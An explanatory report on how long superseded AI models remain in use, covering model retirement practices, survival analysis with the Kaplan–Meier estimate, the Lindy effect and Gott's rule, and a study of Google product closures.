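# How long AI models stay in use: the Lindy effect, the evidence, and the risk from superseded models

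## What counts as a model still being in use

A superseded AI model is one whose developer, or a rival, has released a better model for the same purpose. Superseded models usually remain available after their replacements arrive, and how long they last depends first on where they run. A hosted model runs only on the servers of its provider or a licensed cloud company, and customers send it requests through a programming interface (API). When the provider retires it, it stops working for everyone. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Each downloaded copy runs until its owner stops it.

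Forecasting how much longer a superseded model will stay in use requires a record of how long earlier models lasted. One candidate rule for such forecasts is the Lindy effect, in which a thing's expected remaining life grows with its age. But measuring lifespans requires an agreed end point, which is hard to settle for AI models.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, compares hosted models with software libraries. A programmer can keep an old copy of a library indefinitely, but once a provider shuts a hosted model down, every request to it fails. For example, the public can no longer use the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, according to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*. No one can shut down an open-weight model this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sites that distribute models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but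 people who have already stored or re-uploaded the weights keep them. The company that hosts a model can also fix a fault for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

Some customers may still be able to use a closed model after its developer retires it. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's own Claude service set their dates separately, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* tells Bedrock customers to go by Amazon's dates alone. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want a model after its shutdown. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation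 commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of the models it retires, so it could bring others back. In all these cases a company that controls the weights decides whether to serve the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop others from running it.

### Four different ends

People use "the end of a model" to mean any of four events. The first is that a successor appears, so the model is superseded. The second is that the provider withdraws the version, so the model is retired. The third is that use falls below a stated level, such as a tenth of its peak. The fourth is that the last running copy stops, possibly on a machine that only its owner knows about.

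Mistral 7B v0.2, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, shows how much these can differ. Mistral (2023) dates the model to 11 December 2023 and its retirement from the company's own service to 30 March 2025. Mistral released the successor, v0.3, on 22 May 2024 (Mistral, 2024). In October 2024, the page for v0.2's instruction-following variant on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carried a notice from Mistral that a newer version was available. The same page showed 1,079,882 downloads in the past month.

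| What ended | When | Age of v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its time as the newest version | 22 May 2024 | 5 months |
| Mistral's own service | 30 March 2025 | 15½ months |
| Downloads above one million a month | later than October 2024 | more than 9 months |
| The last running copy | no known date | unknown |

The million-download threshold is arbitrary, and a download is not the same as a running copy, but any other measure of use would also need a threshold. Retirement dates also differ between companies. Cloudflare, an internet company that ran v0.2 for its own customers, gives 30 May 2026 as its deprecation date, fourteen months after Mistral retired the model. Mistral's page for the retired model still links to the weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so people can start new copies long after the official retirement.

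A purely hosted model can be retired in stages as well. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, by which point only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's very large user base was choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Business and education customers kept it inside custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers can call two dated versions of GPT-4o through the API until 14 January 2027. A researcher who wants one retirement date for GPT-4o therefore has at least three to choose from, spread over eleven months, and must also decide how to treat the withdrawal that OpenAI reversed.

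Use of a model usually falls sharply before it is retired. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. Half of the retired versions stayed in service for at least eight months after their share of revenue fell below a tenth of its peak. In a fast-growing market, a version's revenue can rise even as its share drops sharply, so a usage half-life, the time in which use falls by half, is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the amount of use or the share.

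Companies use the word "deprecated" differently. At Anthropic, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date. At Microsoft, customers can't create new deployments of a deprecated model, but existing ones keep running until retirement. The vale.rocks essay describes OpenAI using the word for models that were no longer available, but OpenAI now uses it for models that still work and have a shutdown date. In this report, deprecation means the announcement that a model will be retired, retirement means the date a provider stops serving a version, and service life means the time from release to retirement.

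### Why the unit is the version

A version is one fixed set of trained weights with its own release date. Zhang and colleagues use it as their unit because it does not change after release. A model trained in 2024 answers a query today as it did on its first day. Weights do not wear out, so a version goes out of use only when somebody chooses to stop running it or stop sending it queries.

A product name can stay in use long after individual versions sold under it have been retired. Anthropic has sold models called Sonnet since early 2024, and three of them were still active in December 2026. Over the same period the company retired six dated Sonnet versions, each between twelve and seventeen months after the date in its identifier. Counting versions is far more useful for guessing when the next one will be retired, because it records six retirements and three models still active, while counting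 by name records only one product, almost three years old and still in use.

The model behind a name can also change without users noticing. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, an application that asks for "mistral-medium-latest" automatically gets the newest version. An application that names an exact version stays on the same weights, unless the model is experimental or a preview, which Mistral reserves the right to update silently. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new set of weights on 24 November 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer was unsure whether the plain name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

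Models with open weights also raise the question of whether a derivative counts as the original model. By October 2024, the Hugging Face page for the instruction-following variant of Mistral 7B v0.2 listed 356 fine-tuned models, 112 merges with other models and 83 compressed copies made by other people. Each derivative has its own weights, so it counts as a separate version for measuring lifespans. For measuring harm, however, it is not entirely separate, because it can inherit the original's flaws.

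### Measuring lifespans when some models are still running

Five invented models illustrate the question of how long a model lasts. A, B and C stopped running after 6, 12 and 18 months. D and E are still running at 9 and 30 months.

Averaging only the three that have ended gives (6 + 12 + 18) / 3 = 12 months, which must be too low for all five because E has already lasted two and a half times as long. The endings recorded at any moment over-represent short lives, because most things that will last a long time have not ended yet. The New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, in its *Posts from March 2013* (2013), found this mistake in a Guardian story that put the life of a Google service at 1,459 days, or four years, by averaging only the services Google had cancelled. The blog noted that the same method would give people born in the twenty-first century a life expectancy of about five years.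 Including the running time of a handful of live Google services, such as search and maps, raised the estimate to about six and a half years.

Statisticians call D and E censored because we know their present ages but not their final lifespans. Treating them as if they went out of use today gives an average lifespan of 75 / 5 = 15 months, which is still too low because both will stay in use for some time yet.

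The survival function S(t) is the fraction of things still in use at age t, which starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends now, given that it has lasted until now. If the hazard never changed with age, StatsChat's rule would estimate the average lifetime by dividing all the observed running time, including that of the survivors, by the number of endings. For the five models, that is 75 / 3 = 25 months, equivalent to a hazard of 4 percent a month. But a constant hazard is a strong assumption, and it rules out the Lindy effect.

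The Kaplan–Meier estimate does without it. At each age at which something ends, one counts the models under observation just before that age, works out what fraction of them got past it, and multiplies the fractions together:

S(t) = product, over all ending ages up to t, of (1 − d/n)

where n is the number under observation and d the number that end at that age. A censored model counts in n for as long as its record lasts and then drops out, without counting as an ending.

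| Age in months | Under observation just before | What happens | Fraction that gets past | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | A ends | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 4 | D's record stops | no change | 0.80 |
| 12 | 3 | B ends | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 2 | C ends | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 1 | E's record stops | no change | 0.27 |

Although D has no recorded end, it raises the count at month 6 because it is one of the four models still in use after that. It does not affect the steps at 12 and 18 months because it provides no evidence about them.

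The curve first drops below one half at 18 months, so the median life is 18 months, compared with 12 for the dead models alone. The average life is the area under the curve. Up to month 30, that area is 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.533 + 12 × 0.267 = 17.2 months. The true average can only be higher, because an estimated 27 percent of models are still running at that point. A curve based only on the three dead models would have reached zero at month 18.

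Five models are far too few for a reliable curve, and its right-hand end depends entirely on E. The method also assumes that models whose records stop early have the same prospects as others that reached the same age. D's record is short only because D is new. If developers have begun to retire new models faster than old ones, D will probably not last as long as the older models did, and the curve will overestimate its lifespan. Zhang and colleagues apply the same estimator to 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and treat those still in service in November 2026 as censored.

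### Legacy-model risk

Legacy-model risk is harm that arises because superseded models remain in use. For example, an old model that can be tricked in a way that its successor resists adds harm for as long as people rely on it. Spam sent using an old model doesn't count if the spammer would have sent the same messages with a newer one.

One can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the number of copies by the average time each one runs after a better model appears, and then by the harm a copy does per month. (For a hosted model, which has no copies in private hands, the number of requests replaces copies and running time.) All three factors are needed, as a survey of exposed machines illustrates. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that ran open-weight models through a program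 called Ollama and answered requests from the public internet. No central authority can switch them off. Only 13 percent of the machines accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations, while 36 percent appeared just once, so the number of machines doesn't show how long they run. Harm per machine also varies. About 48 percent advertised the ability to call other software, which lets a model take actions as well as produce text. The survey included models of every age and missed machines that their owners keep private, so its total is not a count of superseded copies.

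A mistake about survivors does the most damage to the estimate of running time. If a better model had superseded each of the five invented models at the age of 6 months, the three dead ones would have run for 0, 6 and 12 months after being superseded, an average of 6. The Kaplan–Meier curve gives 11.2 months between month 6 and month 30, nearly twice as much. If the number of copies and the monthly harm stay the same, the estimated risk nearly doubles too.

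## The Lindy effect as a statistical model

The Lindy effect is the claim that a model that has been in use for three years will probably stay in use longer from now on than one released yesterday. Under a constant hazard, where a model's chance of being retired doesn't change with age, the two would have the same prospects. Since 1964, writers have used the name for several different claims, only some of which lead to a definite forecast.

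### From comedians to survival curves

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to talk about show business. Albert Goldman described their theory in a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, which the website Legal Evolution quotes. A comedian with a weekly or monthly television programme had little chance of lasting beyond the first season, while one who kept to specials and guest appearances might last into old age. They reasoned that comedians have limited material and use it up on air. This is nearly the reverse of the modern Lindy effect, because more past exposure leaves a comedian with less material for the future. Legal Evolution nevertheless summarises the theory as life expectancy in direct proportion to exposure.

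The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reused the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for a different rule. He wrote that however much a person has produced so far, their collected works will on average "continue for an equal additional amount". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), credits Mandelbrot with the first clear statement of the effect and is unsure whether Goldman's comedians had the same principle in mind.

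Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile* (2012) extended the rule to anything without a natural upper limit on its life. If a book has been in print for forty years, Taleb expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more years, he expects another fifty. He also wrote that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", which doesn't fit his example, where ten years of survival add only ten years to the forecast. In a footnote, he treats a remaining life expectancy equal to current age as a special case, and his general claim is only that the life expectancy of such things increases with every day they survive.

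Eliazar (2017) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Lindy's Law*, using the term "anti-aging" for things whose expected remaining life grows as they get older. Eliazar also worked out a version that replaces the mean remaining life with the median, the time within which half of the things of a given age will end.

Ord distinguishes a broad version of the Lindy effect, in which remaining life rises with age by an unspecified amount, from two narrow versions. In the narrow versions, present age equals either the mean remaining life, as Mandelbrot claimed, or the median remaining life.

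### What each claim requires of the survival curve

The survival function S(t) follows from the hazard: S(t) equals e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve up to age t. If the hazard is a constant k, that area is kt and S(t) = e^(−kt). The chance that something aged t lasts a further time x is then

S(t + x) / S(t) = e^(−k(t + x)) / e^(−kt) = e^(−kx)

The age t cancels out, so there is no Lindy effect. If the five invented models had the constant hazard estimated earlier, their mean remaining life would be 25 months at every age. Radioactive atoms of a single kind behave this way.

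If the hazard falls with age, each halving of the survivors takes longer than the last, and remaining life rises. The broad claim requires only a falling hazard, which curves of many shapes have. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) examined how long facts stay current in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. The best-fitting curve was log-normal, with a hazard that rises to a peak and then declines. The hazard was already declining over most of the observed range of lifetimes, so older facts in that range were less likely to be superseded.

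The narrow claims need a more specific curve, the Pareto distribution:

S(t) = (m/t)^α for t ≥ m

Here m is the shortest possible lifespan and α sets how fast survival falls. The hazard is α/t, so it halves whenever age doubles. The mean remaining life at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by the height of the curve at t:

mean remaining life = t^α × ∫ from t to ∞ of u^(−α) du = t^α × t^(1−α)/(α − 1) = t/(α − 1)

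The area is finite only if α is above 1. Mean remaining life equals age when α = 2.

The median remaining life is the time x in which survival halves:

(t/(t + x))^α = 1/2, so x = t × (2^(1/α) − 1)

This equals t when α = 1. For something that is 12 months old, the two formulas give:

| α | Mean remaining life | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting another 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | infinite | 36 months | 71% |
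| 1 | infinite | 12 months | 50% |
| 2 | 12 months | 5 months | 25% |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 12.5% |

The two narrow claims therefore cannot both hold. With α = 2, the mean remaining life of a year-old model is 12 months, but three in four will end sooner, and a few very long survivors pull the average up. With α = 1, a year-old model has an even chance of lasting another 12 months, but the mean remaining life is infinite. Someone who says that a year-old model "should last another year" has to decide which claim they mean, because the chance that it will is 25% with α = 2 and 50% with α = 1.

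Eliazar also proved the converse for the mean. If mean remaining life is always p times age, the survival curve must be Pareto. Under this assumption, the area under S beyond t equals p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides gives −S = pS + ptS′, which rearranges to −S′/S = (1 + 1/p)/t. The left-hand side is the hazard, so the hazard has the Pareto form α/t, with α = 1 + 1/p. Exponents from different papers are not always comparable. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024), which models how long signals from extraterrestrial technology might last, uses the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so its exponent of 3 corresponds to α = 2 in the table.

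Ord finds the median version more useful. It works for any α above zero, whereas the mean at α = 1 or below depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any on record. If some new cause cut those extreme lifespans short, an infinite mean would become finite, while the median might hardly change. For forecasting, the choice of curve matters less than whether the hazard rises or falls. John D. Cook notes that a Pareto curve simplifies the calculation, but any decreasing hazard leads to the same qualitative conclusion.

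### Why remaining life might rise with age

Taleb explains the Lindy effect by arguing that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive. An institution that learns from one crisis may handle the next one better, and its own hazard then falls over time. A model version can't improve this way because its weights never change. But people can build more software around it each year, which would make it harder to replace.

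A population can show the Lindy effect even when each member's hazard is constant, provided that hazards differ between members. Those with high hazards mostly end early, so the survivors are increasingly the ones with low hazards, and the hazard of the group falls. Ord's example is radioactive isotopes, which show a Lindy effect when taken together, although no single isotope does. In a related result, Finkelstein and Vaupel proved in *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime* that greater variety among individuals increases the relative length of life after reproduction, while spare parts and the capacity for repair, which make each individual sturdier, reduce it.

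Uncertainty about a single object has the same mathematical effect as variety in a population. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls, every proportion being equally likely at the start. Someone draws balls one at a time, returning each to the urn, and the first n are all white. Averaged over all the proportions, the chance of n white balls in a row is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the next ball is also white is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that it is black is 1/(n + 2). After ten white balls the chance of a black one is 1 in 12, and after a hundred it is 1 in 102. The chance falls, even though the contents of the urn stay the same, because a long run of white balls is evidence that the urn contains few black ones. The chance that the next n + 1 draws are all white is one half, so a run of white balls has about an even chance of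 doubling in length.

Ord carries this over to continuous time. Let an object have a constant hazard k that could be anything from 0 to K, with all values equally likely. The chance that it survives to age t is the average of the exponential curves:

S(t) = (1/K) × ∫ from 0 to K of e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

As t grows, e^(−Kt) approaches 0 and S(t) approaches 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. The effective hazard approaches 1/t, and the median remaining life approaches the current age.

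Suppose a model's monthly hazard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 percent. The effective hazard starts at the average, 4 percent, and falls to 3.4 percent after one year, 2.3 percent after three years and 1.6 percent after five. The median remaining life is 20 months at release, 25 months at one year and 61 months at five years. The Lindy estimate, which sets remaining life equal to age, is therefore very close to the median for the five-year-old model and about half the median for the one-year-old. It is useless for a new release because it gives a remaining life of zero.

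The prior need not be uniform. *The Median Residual Lifetime* links a gamma distribution of hazards, which can be bell-like or sloping, to a shifted Pareto curve whose median remaining life rises linearly with age. In such mixtures, α depends on how common very low hazards are. It is 1 if hazards near zero are as likely as slightly higher ones, and 2 if the density of hazards rises from zero in proportion to k, which makes long survivors rarer. The difference between the two narrow claims can therefore depend on how many members of a population have hazards near zero, which is hard to learn from a short record.

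Even objects that wear out can show the effect. Ord lets the hazard change with age t as k × t^β, with k again uniform between 0 and K, and the survival curve then ends in a Pareto tail with α = β + 1. When β = 1, each object's hazard doubles as its age doubles. But to someone who doesn't know k, a survivor's expected remaining life still rises in step with its age, because longer survival is stronger evidence that the object was well made.

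Taleb proposed another mechanism in 2021. Each object starts with the same robustness, which then drifts up and down at random, and the object's life ends when its robustness hits a lower barrier. Old objects have probably drifted far from the barrier, so they tend to have more life left. As in the urn model, age is evidence of robustness but does not cause it. The survival curve has α = 1/2, so the median remaining life is three times the present age.

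### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the median version without using a survival curve. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his trip, so there was an even chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott concluded that the Wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

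He published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special. For 95 percent confidence, the observer must be somewhere between 1/40 and 39/40 of the way through, which gives

age/39 < remaining life < 39 × age

The chance that something lasts for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). When Y = 1, the chance is one half, which is the median Lindy claim. The formula is the Pareto curve with α = 1.

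Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports two tests of the formula. On the day the 1993 paper appeared, he found 44 plays and musicals listed as running on and off Broadway, and he called each theatre to ask how long the show had been open. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95 percent limits, where about two misses would have been typical. The other test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. By July 2003, the formula had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55 percent, and one case was still undecided.

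These results are close to what the rule predicts, but the upper limit of each interval is 1,521 times the lower one. For *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, the rule predicted a further run of between 100 days and 415 years, and the show closed after another 2,663 days. Gott's counts also test only the 95 percent interval, not how often remaining life exceeded present age, which would test the Lindy estimate directly. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle's study of 2,256 leaders, which Gott quotes, is better evidence for the broad claim. Time already in power predicted how much longer a leader would stay better than any other variable they examined.

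Records of similar cases can narrow the forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed that to between 72 and 4,295 days. Constitutional term limits and past rates of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. He served 2,795 more days. Gott accepts that such estimates can be sharper and recommends his rule when no records exist. He also says not to use it at a wedding, because guests are there to see the beginning of the marriage.

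### The dispute over Gott's rule

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) tested the rule on cases with known answers. The rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. For an excited atom that has an average life of 20 minutes and has already lasted 15, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of lasting another hour. The true figure is 5 percent, however long the atom has already lasted.

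Caves accepts that half of all things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, if they started at random times. He objects to using this once the age of a particular thing is known. In a second paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he imagines a fan at a baseball game announcing that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives. This may well be true, but it doesn't give a 60-year-old in the crowd an even chance of reaching 120. Once the age t is known, the chance of lasting another Y × t is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), where S is the survival curve for that kind of thing. This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) only if survival falls as 1/t.

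Gott's second derivation starts from a prior belief about the total lifespan T. If a person knows nothing about T, every order of magnitude should be equally likely, so the prior probability density is proportional to 1/T. The chance of finding the thing at its present age is also proportional to 1/T, because a longer life includes more ages at which it could be found. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for all lifespans longer than the present age, which is again the Pareto curve with α = 1.

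Caves replies that this leaves out a factor of T, because someone who looks at a random moment is more likely to find a long-lasting thing than a short-lived one, in proportion to its lifespan T. (Balbi and Grimaldi rely on the same effect. If signals start at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts.) This factor cancels the 1/T, so learning the thing's age only rules out lifespans shorter than that age. To get Gott's rule, one would have to start from a density of 1/T².

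Gott answers that someone who doesn't know the typical lifespan should be just as ignorant about the lifespans of things found in progress, so the 1/T prior already includes the weighting. Caves agrees that the rule follows if 1/T describes things already known to be in progress. They agree on the algebra but disagree about how often anyone is that ignorant. Caves says the rule is the best available bet when a thing has no identifiable time scale, but that most human institutions have several, such as a generation, a career, or the time it takes for fashions to change. Gott says he uses the vague prior because he doesn't know the scale, which is compatible with there being one.

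*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) criticises some details of Gott's argument but defends its central insight, that in many circumstances greater age makes a longer future more likely. It describes an astronaut who lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. If the astronaut knows nothing else about the geysers, it is sensible to expect one that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. This meets Caves's condition, because the astronaut has no idea how long such eruptions last. Age would stop being a good guide once the astronaut had watched a few dozen eruptions from start to finish.

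In December 1999 Caves also drew up a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance, so Gott's expected gain was $3,000. According to Physics World, Gott considered the bet biased against his theory and said, "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by June 2008, before any could have doubled its age. Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, since the oldest dogs are special by definition. That is a fair defence, but it limits the rule's use, because anyone who asks about a particular old model has already picked it out by its age.

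Outcomes that fall inside Gott's intervals can also be weak evidence for the rule. In 1996 he predicted with 95 percent confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again between about 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success. Caves calculates that the rule gave only a 10 percent chance of a win by then, while assuming that every team had an equal chance each year would have given 26 percent. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) proposed similar bets, noting that the formula gave the World Wide Web a less than even chance of surviving until about 2025. The Web has survived, but one result at nearly even odds proves little about the rule.

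### Calibrated and accurate estimates

An estimate of remaining life is calibrated, in Ord's sense, if it is too high as often as it is too low. It is accurate if it is usually close. Suppose that everyone lived to exactly 80, and that once a year a forecaster estimated that each person would live for as many more years as they had already lived. The estimate would be 40 years too low for a 20-year-old and 60 years too high for a 70-year-old. Over a whole life, half the estimates would be too low and half too high. The forecaster would therefore be perfectly calibrated but wrong by 40 years on average, while someone who knew that everyone lives to 80 would make no error.

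The same reasoning works for any set of lifespans, because every life has a first half and a second half. A well-calibrated record, such as Gott's with world leaders, is therefore not evidence of a Lindy effect. Gott calculates that his 95 percent interval would be right for 96 percent of all people alive in 1993, even though humans do not show the effect. The median from the true survival curve is also calibrated, and it has the smallest average error of any estimate. The Lindy estimate equals this median at every age when survival follows the Pareto curve with α = 1.

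Calibration also requires ages that are spread evenly over the whole of each life. The six old dogs did not meet this condition, and models in a fast-growing field don't either, because too many of them are young. If developers release more models every year and lifespans don't change, most models in use on a given day will be young, and the Lindy estimate will be too low for more than half of them.

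Ord also distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifespans of a group, from an epistemic one, which appears in a well-informed person's forecasts. The empirical effect can be tested. Many insects, frogs and grasses show it over much of their lives because most of their young die early, even though they are perishable and so fall outside Taleb's class of things that should show it. The epistemic effect depends on what the forecaster knows, so an experiment can't refute it, but one can ask whether the prior belief behind it was reasonable. If the forecaster knows the true distribution of lifespans, either both effects are present or neither is.

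A falling hazard in a group produces the same survival curve whether each member is growing stronger or the weak ones are dropping out. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to inspect individual members or run repeated trials on one of them. The cause matters for forecasts about a single model, because the group's hazard can fall as weak models drop out even if that model's own position isn't improving.

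### When the effect fades

The mixture argument works only if some hazards are arbitrarily close to zero. If every hazard is at least some minimum ε, the effective hazard can never fall below ε and the mean remaining life can never exceed 1/ε. In Ord's uniform example, the effective hazard at high ages becomes roughly ε + 1/t, so the Lindy effect is visible while 1/t is larger than ε and disappears as 1/t becomes much smaller. For example, if competition for computer chips gave every hosted model at least a 2 percent chance of retirement each month, the mean remaining life would level off at no more than 50 months.

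The Lindy effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age. Uncertainty about the hazard's scale can no longer produce the effect, because the rise soon outweighs what we learn about an individual's strength from its survival. Human mortality in later life follows this pattern. According to figures posted under Cook's note, a newborn British girl can expect to live another 81 years, a 21-year-old woman another 62 and a 65-year-old woman another 20. Ord suggests that this rising hazard, more than any fixed upper limit, may be why people don't show the effect.

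The Lindy estimate can also stop applying when the forecaster learns more, even if the lifespans themselves don't change. A forecaster who has studied a life table based on millions of deaths learns almost nothing new about human mortality when one more person reaches 50. The forecast then comes from the survival curve, and expected remaining life rises with age only if that curve is heavy-tailed. Cook's derivation assumes that the forecaster knows only a technology's age, so signs that the technology is in decline would change the estimate.

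The extreme case is a known end date. Caves imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and wakes to find that it has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance of at least ten more minutes, but the prisoner has exactly ten. Users of a hosted model are in a similar position once they receive a deprecation notice. The two versions of GPT-4o still in OpenAI's API are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027, whatever their age.

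## How long software, online services and older predictive models have lasted

Software shows a Lindy effect only if its hazard falls with age, and measuring that hazard requires a record that includes products still running. The essayist Gwern compiled one for Google in *Predicting Google closures* after the company announced in March 2013 that it would shut down Google Reader, its service for following blogs and news sites. The record covers 350 products that Google launched before the end of that month. Google had closed or set a closing date for 123 of them, and the other 227 were still running on 1 April 2013.

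### Google's products, living and closed

Most of the 350 were online services (234) or programs (92). Gwern counted a product as ended when Google gave it up. Neglected products therefore counted as live for as long as they worked, while any that Google handed to someone else counted as closed, even if they carried on. For example, Google dropped App Inventor, a tool for building phone apps, in December 2011, and MIT took it over half a year later. For products that came with a purchased company, Gwern measured the lifespan from the purchase. Lifespans defined this way are similar in meaning to the service life of a hosted model.

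The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the products' median life was 2,824 days, or 7.7 years. The 95 percent confidence interval starts at 2,095 days and has no upper limit, because too few products had closed to estimate one.

Gwern also saw a high early death rate that eased from about 2,000 days onwards. Biologists call this pattern a type III survivorship curve, typical of species that produce many offspring and lose most of them young. It would amount to a broad Lindy effect and would suit a company that launches many products to see which succeed.

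But the evidence for it is weak. Gwern expected a constant hazard to produce a straight line and took the curve's levelling off as evidence against one. A constant hazard gives a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, and the published code uses an ordinary axis, where the curve levels off even if the hazard is constant.

A constant hazard fits the median well. The 350 products had run for an average of 1,511 days each, a total of 528,850 product-days, with one closure per 4,300 product-days. If the hazard never changed, half of all products would close within 0.693 × 4,300 = 2,980 days, which is 6 percent above the Kaplan–Meier median and well inside its confidence interval.

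The effect of age is also hard to separate from that of launch date. Any Google product that had run for more than 2,000 days by April 2013 was launched before late 2007, and Gwern suspected that the company's habits had changed around 2005, when it began to launch far more products. The 33 products from before 2005 had 37 percent of the closure hazard of later ones with similar traits, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If Google's early products were always safer, the oldest survivors would look safe even if no product became safer with age, and a product launched in 2012 would be no safer at ten years old than when it was new.

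Closures also depended on the year. Larry Page became Google's chief executive in April 2011 and promised "more wood behind fewer arrows", and a wave of closures followed in late 2011 and 2012. Most of Google's products were young at the time, so these closures raised the closure rate among young products. Older products might have been closed at a similar rate if there had been more of them.

### What predicted closure, and how the forecasts did

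Gwern used a Cox model, which estimates how much each trait multiplies the hazard at every age. Social networking products had nearly twice the hazard of others. Popularity, measured by how many web pages mentioned a product, had the clearest effect. Ten times as many mentions were associated with about half the hazard. The other estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, including those for whether Google earned money directly from a product, had bought it from another company, or had released its source code.

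The popularity result has a flaw that Gwern points out. All the web searches date from April 2013, sometimes years after a product had closed, so a low count may be a result of the closure. The traits didn't help much with prediction either. Guessing that every product was still alive would have been right for 65 percent of them, and a regression on the traits was right for 68 percent. (That regression ignored how long each product had been running.)

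The study also published forecasts of the chance that each of fifteen live products would survive another five years, along with Gwern's own guesses. The table shows the eight products with the lowest forecasts. The last column comes from Killed by Google, a website that lists products Google has shut down.

| Product | Model's forecast | Gwern's guess | March 2018 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
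| Google+ | 79% | 85% | running | closed in 2019 |
| Analytics | 76% | 97% | running | not listed as closed |
| Chrome | 70% | 95% | running | not listed as closed |
| Calendar | 66% | 95% | running | not listed as closed |
| Docs | 63% | 95% | running | not listed as closed |
| Voice | 44% | 50% | running | not listed as closed |
| FeedBurner | 43% | 35% | running | not listed as closed |
| Project Glass | 37% | 50% | closed | closed |

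The model's fifteen forecasts add up to 11.4 expected survivors, and Gwern's guesses to 12.3. By Gwern's count, fourteen products survived, so both sets were too pessimistic. Predicting that all fifteen would last would have given a smaller average squared error (0.067) than Gwern's guesses (0.074) or the model's forecasts (0.083). The sample is small, though, and favourable because most of the products were famous.

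Even the single failure, Google Glass, counts as one only if the later business version is treated as a separate product. Google withdrew the first version of these computerised spectacles in about 2015. But Killed by Google also lists a business version that ran for about six years and closed in 2023, so a version of Glass was in use in March 2018.

The model also ranked every live product by risk. Google has since closed two of the ten ranked safest, the photo organiser Picasa and the browser add-on Toolbar, and Gwern had doubted that either was so safe. At least three of the ten ranked riskiest have also closed since. Schemer closed within about a year, while Cloud Messaging and Correlate lasted until 2019. A fourth, Hotpot, had closed in 2011 and should not have been included among the live products.

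### Exponential fits to closed products

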